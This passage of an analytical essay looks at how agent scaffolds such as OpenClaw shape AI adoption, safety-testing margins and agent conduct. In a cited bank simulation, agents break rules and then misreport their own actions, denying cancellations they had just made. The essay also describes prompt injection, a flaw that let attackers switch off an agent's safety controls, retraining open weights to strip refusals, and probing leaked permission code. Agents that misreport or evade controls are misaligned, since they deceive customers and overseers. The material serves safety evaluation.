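| Reorganizing around the agent | Often unnecessary | Years |

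As with factories that changed over at different times, slow steps spread out the total gain, because people finish them at different times.

### A personal agent that spread in weeks

Installations of a new scaffold can spread very fast, as they did with OpenClaw, a free personal agent that the developer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project. Willison (2026) dates its first code to November 25, 2025. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot for a few days, and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

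OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and connects a model to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Users can text it to read email, manage files, browse the web and run commands. According to catalaize's *OpenClaw*, it also works through a checklist while the user is away and sends a message only if something needs attention. It stores its memory in plain text files.

The program attracted little attention for two months. *Agents Unleashed* reports that a post on the technology forum Hacker News then set off a rush in late January. OpenClaw announced soon afterwards that its site had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. It also had more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them. Willison counted 196,000 stars on February 15, and the Openclaw Newsletter reported 241,000 around March 1. The project therefore gained about 6,000 stars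 a day in early February and about 3,200 a day in late February, down from 25,000 on one day in January.

The number of users is much less certain. *Agents Unleashed* mentions millions of installations within days. The foundation that now runs OpenClaw later claimed that 4.5 million new "claws" were being created every week. That rate would produce 234 million in a year, so the figure presumably includes many copies that people soon abandon. The security company Admin By Request gave a more cautious figure of over 135,000 copies reachable from the public internet in mid-February. If that is right, at least that many were running less than three months after Steinberger wrote the first code.

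Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports that interest had fallen well below its March peak by the end of August.

### Ability or access?

OpenClaw did not come with a new model. Its setup guide said that any model would work and recommended Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use without OpenClaw. Infinity Compliance reports that Steinberger said in a talk, "The real transformation is not the technology, it's the access." Binns (2026) likewise argues in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that the program feels new but isn't.

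Before OpenClaw, Claude Code could already run commands and edit files on a user's computer. OpenClaw's timed checks also let an agent act without being asked each time, so it can warn a parent about tomorrow's homework. OpenClaw suggests using it this way, to watch an inbox for emails from a child's school. It also suggests having the agent find the receipt for an iPad and tell the user's brother which model it was. A capable model could do either task once it had access to the inbox, but people had lacked an easy way to give it that access and leave it running.

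Better models could also explain the timing. The blogger sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*, quotes Willison's view that coding agents "got good" in November 2025, the month OpenClaw began. If so, OpenClaw arrived as soon as models could make good use of it, and only its audience was late, by two months. The same program might have disappointed people a year earlier, as Auto-GPT did in 2023. Running OpenClaw with a model from early 2025 would be an easy way to test this.

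### Giving an agent the keys

A home user can give an agent access to their email in a few minutes, and many people did so before the software was safe. One flaw let a malicious web page steal the token that proves a user's identity, with only a single click by the user. An attacker could then take control of the agent, switch off its safety controls and run commands on the computer, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The developers fixed the flaw shortly before it became public on February 3, but the fix protected only people who installed the update.

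Admin By Request's *OpenClaw Went from Viral AI Agent to Security Crisis* adds that many of the exposed copies required no authentication, and that attackers had planted malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's "skills" marketplace. Admin By Request sells security products, so it has a reason to stress such dangers. But OpenClaw's own January announcement described prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, as an unsolved problem for the whole industry. Fortune (2026) reported expert warnings that autonomous agents make too many errors and are vulnerable to malware.

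Some users responded by limiting their agents' access. Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents, partly to isolate them. This is sensible, but an agent on an empty computer can't do much until its owner connects it to real accounts. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and wrote on his blog, steipete, that he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which he thought would need much more work on safety.

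Companies have more to lose. At a conference in March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that an agent inside a corporate network can read sensitive employee data, run code and communicate with the outside world. Nvidia responded with NemoClaw, a more secure design built around OpenClaw. According to Fierce Network, it installs with a single command, so a company could have it running the same day but could still spend months deciding which files it may open.

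OpenClaw became more suitable for companies only with version 2.0, at the end of August. Franzen reports that this version added permissions for different roles, stronger approval controls, and better records of what agents do. Some of the features that companies need therefore arrived nine months after the program's release, although hobbyists had taken it up within about two months.

Version 2.0 is also a rare example of scaffold improvements arriving together. The developers had put out 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. Then they released nothing for almost seven weeks, and version 2.0 contained roughly half of all the changes ever made to the program. Many of those changes made OpenClaw easier to install or to share with colleagues, so they probably did more to attract users than to expand what the agent could do.

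### Learning to delegate

The best data on how people learn to use an agent come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It measures the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches it works before it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months.

The longest turns changed much more. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

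This rise in the length of the longest turns was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if turn length depended only on what models can do, it would have jumped with each new model. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were gradually trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work, while the product also improved. There was no jump even in November 2025, when some programmers thought Claude Opus 4.5 and a Claude Code update had brought a step change. But Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and a better agent may finish the same task in less time. The quality of the work could also have jumped without affecting turn length.

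The longest turns were doubling in length about every four months, close to METR's 131-day doubling time for time horizons. If both rates had continued, users would have been handing over longer work about as fast as models became able to do it. But the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to more limited office tasks.

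Users also changed their permission settings slowly. Claude Code normally asks before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 used it in over 40%. Someone who starts five sessions every working day would need about seven months to reach 750.

Growing trust explains only part of this increase. Some users may have changed a default setting they never liked. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions were also probably keener on it from the start than those who gave up.

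### What the deployment overhang means

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic released better models during those months, so the improvement doesn't show how much autonomy the earlier models could have handled.

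Anthropic warns against measuring the overhang by comparing Claude Code's longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes only half the time, and the agent may work far faster than a person. The agent also does these tasks alone, in a test without real consequences.

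Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to do a task that would take a programmer five hours. If the agent stops twice to ask questions, the work might be split into three ten-minute turns. The longest turn is then ten minutes, although the agent has done a five-hour task.

Short turns don't prove that users are holding back, either. Someone who wants one line of code changed doesn't need the agent to work alone for an hour. Claude Code also often stops by itself. It did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to request missing passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Some unused autonomy very likely exists, but we can't tell from these data how much.

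Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, shows more clearly which decisions people keep. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

The study also suggests that knowing the subject matters more than knowing how to program. A model rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never written code could still rank as an expert on an accounting script. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. Much of that gap arises because novices and experts bring different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point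 expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions per instruction, or about 40% from bottom to top.

Novices reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. A new scaffold can't give its users this expertise, but many of them already have it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. These users had all chosen to use a coding agent, so their colleagues might do worse.

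### Who checks the work

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a further stage, which he calls "management by exception", in which software feeds a list of jobs to many agents and people deal only with failures.

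Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses and developers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

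Programmers can change how they check an agent's work fairly easily because they can run the code. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects this could slow the growth of trust. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents. A law firm that has to redo the research to check an agent's memo saves little by installing the agent.

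Agents were still little used outside software engineering in early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the almost one million agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' systems. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few percent. Counting actions exaggerates software's share, since fixing a bug can take dozens of actions and answering a customer only two or three. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, who found that the agents organizations use tend to be simple and supervised by humans.

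### Do organizations set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues think that AI will transform society, but that how quickly people and organizations change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think this delay could be shortened, and want researchers to ask how to make testing and regulation faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

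Others expect much faster change. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, although electricity and the internet took decades. One reason to expect faster adoption is that an agent able to use human tools requires less reorganization, and Aschenbrenner's idea of a drop-in remote worker relies on this.

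OpenClaw supports this argument for individuals. It worked through chat apps that people already had, and it could search an inbox for a receipt without any changes to the inbox. But the person who installed it also owned the inbox and would face the consequences of a mistake. In a hospital, the clerk who wants the agent doesn't own the records, and someone else has to answer for errors. Using existing human tools avoids much of the technical work of adoption, but the hospital still has to decide whether to give the agent access and who is responsible for its errors.

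Easy adoption may also bring smaller gains. Mills that used an electric motor to turn their old shafts avoided rebuilding, but missed most of the benefit. Similarly, a company saves a few minutes when an agent fills in a form faster, but would save more by changing its procedures so that it no longer needs the form. So I expect an early, fairly quick gain from agents that fit existing work, and a larger, slower one from reorganization.

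### More users, or more from each user

A jump in deployed capability can come from more people using agents or from each person getting more done. In simple terms:

*total work = number of users × sessions per user × value per session*

Claude Code's recent growth came from both more users and more valuable sessions, but the number of users grew much faster. It doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The estimated value of an average session, based on what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27% between October and April, or about 4% a month. At that pace, it would rise by only 6% in six weeks. If the new users used the agent as much as everyone else, total work would have roughly doubled in those weeks with little change in the value per session.

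The price estimates are coarse, and Anthropic can't see whether people went on to use what the agent produced. But the kind of work also changed, with fixing broken code falling from 33% of sessions to 19% and writing and data analysis growing from about 10% to 20%. The average may also understate experienced users' gains, because newcomers lower it.

The same effect can hide growing trust. Suppose experienced users auto-approve everything in 40% of their sessions, and then an equal number of newcomers join who do so in 20% of theirs. The average falls to 30%, although nobody has become more cautious and the number of auto-approved sessions has risen by half.

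OpenClaw caused a jump mainly in the number of people using agents. Within weeks, many people who had never had a personal agent were running one, often for reminders and email summaries. The amount of work agents do probably changed only a little.

A sudden rise in what each user gets done is most likely where people have already completed the slow steps of adoption. Suppose a thousand companies let the same supplier's agent answer their customers, look up orders and issue refunds. If the supplier installs a scaffold that raises the share of requests the agent resolves from 40% to 70%, all thousand companies get the improvement that day. They don't have to grant new access or learn a new product, so differences in how quickly they would do so no longer spread the gain over time.

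Programmers have completed most of these steps and seem to have little left to gain from a better scaffold. The hospital clerk could gain much more, but the hospital has completed almost none of the steps.

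## What a later scaffold does to risk and safety testing

When a supplier updates an agent that a thousand companies use, all of them get a more capable system on the same day. The developer's safety tests still date from before the model's release. They measured the capability that testers could elicit then, and a better scaffold can elicit more from the same weights.

### A model that passes its test and later becomes dangerous

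Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes at least 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. A new model completes 45%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Months later, another company publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score by 20 points. The model can now complete 65% of the tasks, although nobody has retrained it and the published test result is still 45%.

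Releasing the model with ordinary safeguards was safe only if:

*test score + later gain < danger threshold*

The developer had a margin of 15 points, but the gain was 20. To allow for a gain that large, it would have to apply stronger safeguards to every model that scores 40% or more. Those safeguards would have covered this model, but they would also restrict models that never become dangerous. Any margin also has to cover sampling error. On a 100-task test, a score of 45% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way.

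A 20-point gain is plausible if the test scaffold was a poor fit for the model, since Starace found a gap of about that size for Claude Opus 4.7. It is much less plausible if testers used a good simple scaffold on a programming task.

Retesting can partly replace a margin, provided the gains arrive gradually. Suppose the 20 points arrive evenly over a year, and the developer retests after six months. The model then scores 55%, which leaves three months to add safeguards before it reaches 60%. If all 20 points arrive in the seventh month instead, the model still scores 45% at six months. It then spends five months above the threshold before the next test.

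### How large a margin would have been enough?

The best-known attempt to forecast with weak and strong elicitation shows how hard it is to choose a margin. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, allowing 50 messages and one attempt per task. With this weak elicitation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold. The best scaffolds typically use more computation and prompts written for the particular benchmark, so only part of the 29-point gap is due to better design.

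Pimpale and colleagues then made two forecasts, one for weak elicitation and one for strong. In both, they used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and used the rating to predict its benchmark score. The weak forecast used only results from their own scaffold, while the strong one also included the best results on public leaderboards.

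| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Date when the best score reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |

The strong forecast turned out roughly right. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a published score of 80.8%, so the forecast's 87% for January was probably a few points too high. Claude Opus 5 had passed 90% by September 2026, well within the forecast's 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

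The weak forecast was far too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is even simpler than the scaffold behind the forecast. Opus 5 passed 90% in the same scaffold more than a year ahead of the weak forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they forecast because their method left out models trained to reason at length before answering.

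A safety tester who had relied on the forecast for weak elicitation would have underestimated the models of early 2026 by more than 20 points, because the newer models needed less scaffolding, not because a scaffold arrived late. The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points between weak and strong elicitation in January 2026, but the actual gap for recent models was only a few points.

Applying that small gap to other fields would be a mistake. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the two forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%, only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because people had put far less effort into eliciting cybersecurity skills. A small gap can therefore mean that a better scaffold has little to add, or that nobody has yet tried hard to build one. A safety tester who assumes the first when the second is true will choose too small a margin.

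The effort spent on scaffolding varies even within a single organization. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds to two of the models in its time-horizon paper and less on the others. For this reason, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

Published research gives policymakers an even less current picture. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested models that were behind the best ones available at the time. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Many papers don't say when they ran their tests, so *Frontier Lag* estimated the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested models with a score on the index, the gap was about a third as large.

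Gringras and Salahshoor also describe how small weaknesses in a test can compound. If nine choices, such as the tools, the prompt and the reasoning setting, each bring out 95% of what a model can do, the whole test brings out only 63% (0.95⁹). This assumes the losses are independent, but in practice a model with more time to reason may partly make up for a poor scaffold.

### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules require

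Anthropic's original 2023 rules set fixed numbers for safety testing, which it later dropped. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these included using 1% of compute for elicitation, a sixfold buffer and tests every three months. The buffer was how much further a tested model could scale up before reaching a danger threshold. The gain Davidson and colleagues estimated for LATS would have used up the whole buffer, but a competent safety test would start from something better than a bare prompt, so the gain over that test would be smaller.

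In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with more general requirements. Testers had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers, and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. Anthropic also had to reassess a model after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase that would normally include scaffolds. It explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. A hurried test with a poor scaffold may indeed reveal less than a careful one three months later.

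Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy updates that some of its early tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. It also said its methods couldn't confidently predict a buffer, but considered this a minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Smooth improvement with scale is only partly reassuring, because a late scaffold can improve performance without any increase in scale.

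Until early 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a safety margin for releasing a model with existing safeguards. The May 2025 version allowed such a release only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to put stronger safeguards in place.

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, sets neither a margin nor a minimum elicitation effort. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks. A new scaffold for an existing model does not trigger a separate analysis.

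A Risk Report can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. If a powerful scaffold appears just after that date, almost seven months could pass before the next report has to cover it. Anthropic may react sooner, and it can include more recent information in a report.

In one respect, the current policy suits agents better than a test of the model alone would. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. A company can bring a system closer to this threshold by giving an existing model more access, even if the model's abilities don't improve.

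OpenAI acknowledges that a test can miss part of a model's ability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, which leaves open how much higher the model's true ability might be. OpenAI plans to combine cheap tests that it can run often with rarer, more rigorous ones. Its *Preparedness Framework* also names areas where the company is working on better elicitation, though they don't yet count as tracked dangers.

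OpenAI's latest major rating takes into account the software around the model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get this rating. The rating means that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is close to a judgment of latent capability, so it should hold up better when new scaffolds appear than a score from one particular scaffold would.

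These rules may soon change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. The company also has to satisfy governments, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

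### Weights that nobody can take back

In the example with the 60% threshold, a developer that learns about the new scaffold can still add filters, limit who may use the model for security work, or withdraw the model, provided it runs the model on its own servers. These steps can't undo harm already done, but they apply to every user at once.

A developer that has published the weights can do none of this. People keep their copies, run them in any scaffold they like and can retrain them to remove refusals. The test before release therefore has to allow for every scaffold people might build while the model is in use. Suppose scaffolds add 5 points a year to what a fixed model can do. A developer that controls access and retests every six months needs a margin of about 2.5 points for this gradual improvement, while the developer of an open model that people use for three years needs 15 points.

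The risk from an old model eventually stops growing because better models replace it. An attacker gains little from improving a three-year-old open model if a newer open one is more capable in a simple scaffold. Defenders can also use the same models and scaffolds to find their own weaknesses first. Open weights also have practical benefits, such as for banks that aren't allowed to send customer data to a foreign company's servers. But a release still can't be reversed, so there is a good case for leaving a larger safety margin and trying harder to elicit a model's capabilities before publishing its weights.

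Stolen weights create a similar problem, although fewer people may have them. This is one reason Anthropic addresses weight theft in its recommendations for nearly every dangerous capability.

A leaked scaffold is less serious. Claude Code's scaffold reportedly leaked in March 2026, but a scaffold contains no weights, and anyone running Claude in it must still use a service that Anthropic or its partners can monitor. The leak could help people build agents around other models, but programmers already had mini-SWE-agent for that. The greater concern is probably security, because someone who can read the code that decides when an agent must ask permission can look for ways around it. Companies should therefore design such controls to work even if attackers know how they operate.

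### Ability and conduct can change separately

A later scaffold can also change how an agent behaves, such as whether it follows its employer's rules or flatters its users. Greater ability doesn't guarantee better behavior, and the same scaffold can improve one model's behavior and worsen another's.

The largest controlled study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found that scaffolds had small effects on safety on average. It analyzed 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, which tested for social bias, false beliefs, misjudged refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, as did a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticized the answer.

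The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It divides a question into parts, has separate copies of the model work on them, and combines the results. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the dividing step usually left out the answer options, so the copies answered as if the questions were open-ended. A final step then had to turn their work into a choice.

This matters because the format of a question alone has a large effect on scores. When the same questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice, the share of unbiased answers was 4.8 points higher and the share free of sycophancy was 19.6 points higher, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 9.2 points lower. Part of these differences comes from scoring, since software read the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones.

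Gringras also tried a scaffold in which three copies of the model each saw the whole question and the software combined their answers. This scaffold made little difference when the form of the question stayed the same. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were acceptable with the scaffold and 772 without it. With open questions, 837 were acceptable with the scaffold and 843 without it.

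The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered the share of good answers by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4. A developer that tested only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

These results are also better evidence about answering questions than about taking actions. In ReAct, the model had only a calculator, a notepad and a way to search the question's text, so it could not move money or delete files. It used a tool in about a quarter of the runs.

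### Five scaffolds in a simulated bank

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as customer service agents for a simulated bank, where they could refund fees, make transfers and cancel loans. Each model handled the same 156 cases in five scaffolds. An agent got a case right if it did everything the bank's manual required and nothing it forbade. The table shows the percentage of cases handled correctly for two of the models and for all four combined.

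| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-flash-next | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks everything up first, and the model decides once | 91.7 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Tool loop with the full manual | 89.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Tool loop that has to search the manual | 82.1 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| Tool loop with a long customer history | 88.5 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Tool loop with a reviewer | 93.6 | 89.7 | 92.1 |

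The choice of scaffold changed Qwen's result by 11.5 points, enough to move it from first to last among the four models. It made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. With 156 cases per combination, the evidence that scaffold choice affects some models more than others is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

The reviewer was a second copy of the same model that approved or blocked each action before the software carried it out. It reduced the share of cases with a forbidden action or message from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the share in which the agents failed to do something they should have done from 1.6% to 1.4%. The reviewer made the agents better at following rules without noticeably changing how well they could help customers, but adding it required about 1.8 times as much input text.

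Other common improvements to a scaffold made agents slightly more likely to break the rules. A long customer history, which should help an agent give personal service, raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%. In the scaffold where agents had to search the manual, they broke the rules in 17.1% of cases when the search missed the relevant section and in 10.3% when it found one. Giving an agent more memory or a larger library of documents could therefore raise both its score on ability tests and its rate of violations.

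Some of the bad conduct came from a lack of ability. Customers could cancel a loan within 14 days, and the models often miscounted the days. The reviewer didn't help with this rule at all, presumably because it miscounted them too. A later scaffold could add a few lines of code to count the days, which would probably fix the problem without any change to the model.

Safety testers also have to check what the agent did, because its messages can misreport it. In 26% of the cases with a violation, the agent denied doing what it had just done. In a typical case, it cancelled a loan after the deadline, then told the customer that it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. Someone who read only the conversation would conclude that the agent had followed the rule. The exact share is uncertain because the customer's second message was scripted and assumed a refusal, which may have prompted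 the false reply.

This happened most often, in 41% of violations, in the scaffold where the model decides once. Huyut traces some of these cases to the reply format, which required the model to list its actions before writing its message. In several cases the model identified its mistake partway through the message, but the software still carried out the cancellation already on the list.

### Teams of agents

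A scaffold that replaces a single agent with a team can also make the system act less safely. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why this sometimes happens on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

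Letting the agents criticize one another or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Oversight may work better when the overseer has authority over the other agents. This fits the other two studies fairly well. The critic in Gringras's scaffold could only advise and made little difference on average, while the reviewer in the simulated bank could stop an action and prevented a third of the violations. The explanation is tentative because the tasks were very different.

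A company that tests a single agent and later installs a scaffold that runs ten of them should test the team as well. Even a very good earlier record for the model doesn't show which agent in the team will deal with a problem.

### Earlier warning or earlier danger?

If late scaffolds cause unpleasant surprises, one remedy would be to build good scaffolds as early as possible. Developers would then test models at closer to their full ability, and companies would learn which controls work while agents were still fairly weak. The objection is that dangerous abilities would also arrive sooner.

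Suppose the best model completes 25% of the tasks in the hacking test today. New models add 10 points a year, and better scaffolds could add 20 points over two years. The developer starts preparing stronger safeguards when the score reaches 50%.

| | Steady scaffold work | One late scaffold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 50% | Month 15 | Month 24 |
| Score reaches 60% | Month 21 | Month 24 |
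| Time to prepare | 6 months | None |

Early work looks worthwhile here because it gives the developer six months to prepare while bringing the danger forward by three. It looks less worthwhile if nobody would otherwise have built the better scaffold until the end of the third year. Without early work, the score would then reach 50% in month 30 and 60% in month 36, so early work would bring the danger forward by 15 months and give no more time to prepare. Its remaining advantage would be a more gradual rise, since the late scaffold would take the score from 55% to 75% in one step.

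The answer therefore depends mainly on how long the scaffold would otherwise have taken and what people would do with the extra time. If most of the speed-up is temporary, Christiano's guess that a day later on is worth more than a day now favors early scaffold work. In programming, many companies are already looking for better scaffolds, so one team holding back would delay them little. In a neglected field such as automated laboratory work, a published scaffold might make a dangerous ability available years earlier.

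Developers can get much of the warning a released scaffold would give, without the danger, by building strong scaffolds for their own tests and keeping them private. Automated searches such as Meta-Harness have made this cheaper. In the original example, a search that found three-quarters of the later 20-point gain before release would have raised the model's score from 45% to 60%, and the developer would have known about the danger from the start.

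Much of what a private search finds may be overfitting to the test, which would make a model look more dangerous than it is. The search can also miss what outsiders will build, such as OpenClaw, which spread before its developers had fixed serious security flaws. So a model developer still needs to retest its older models when a scaffold like that becomes popular, even if it has no new model to release.
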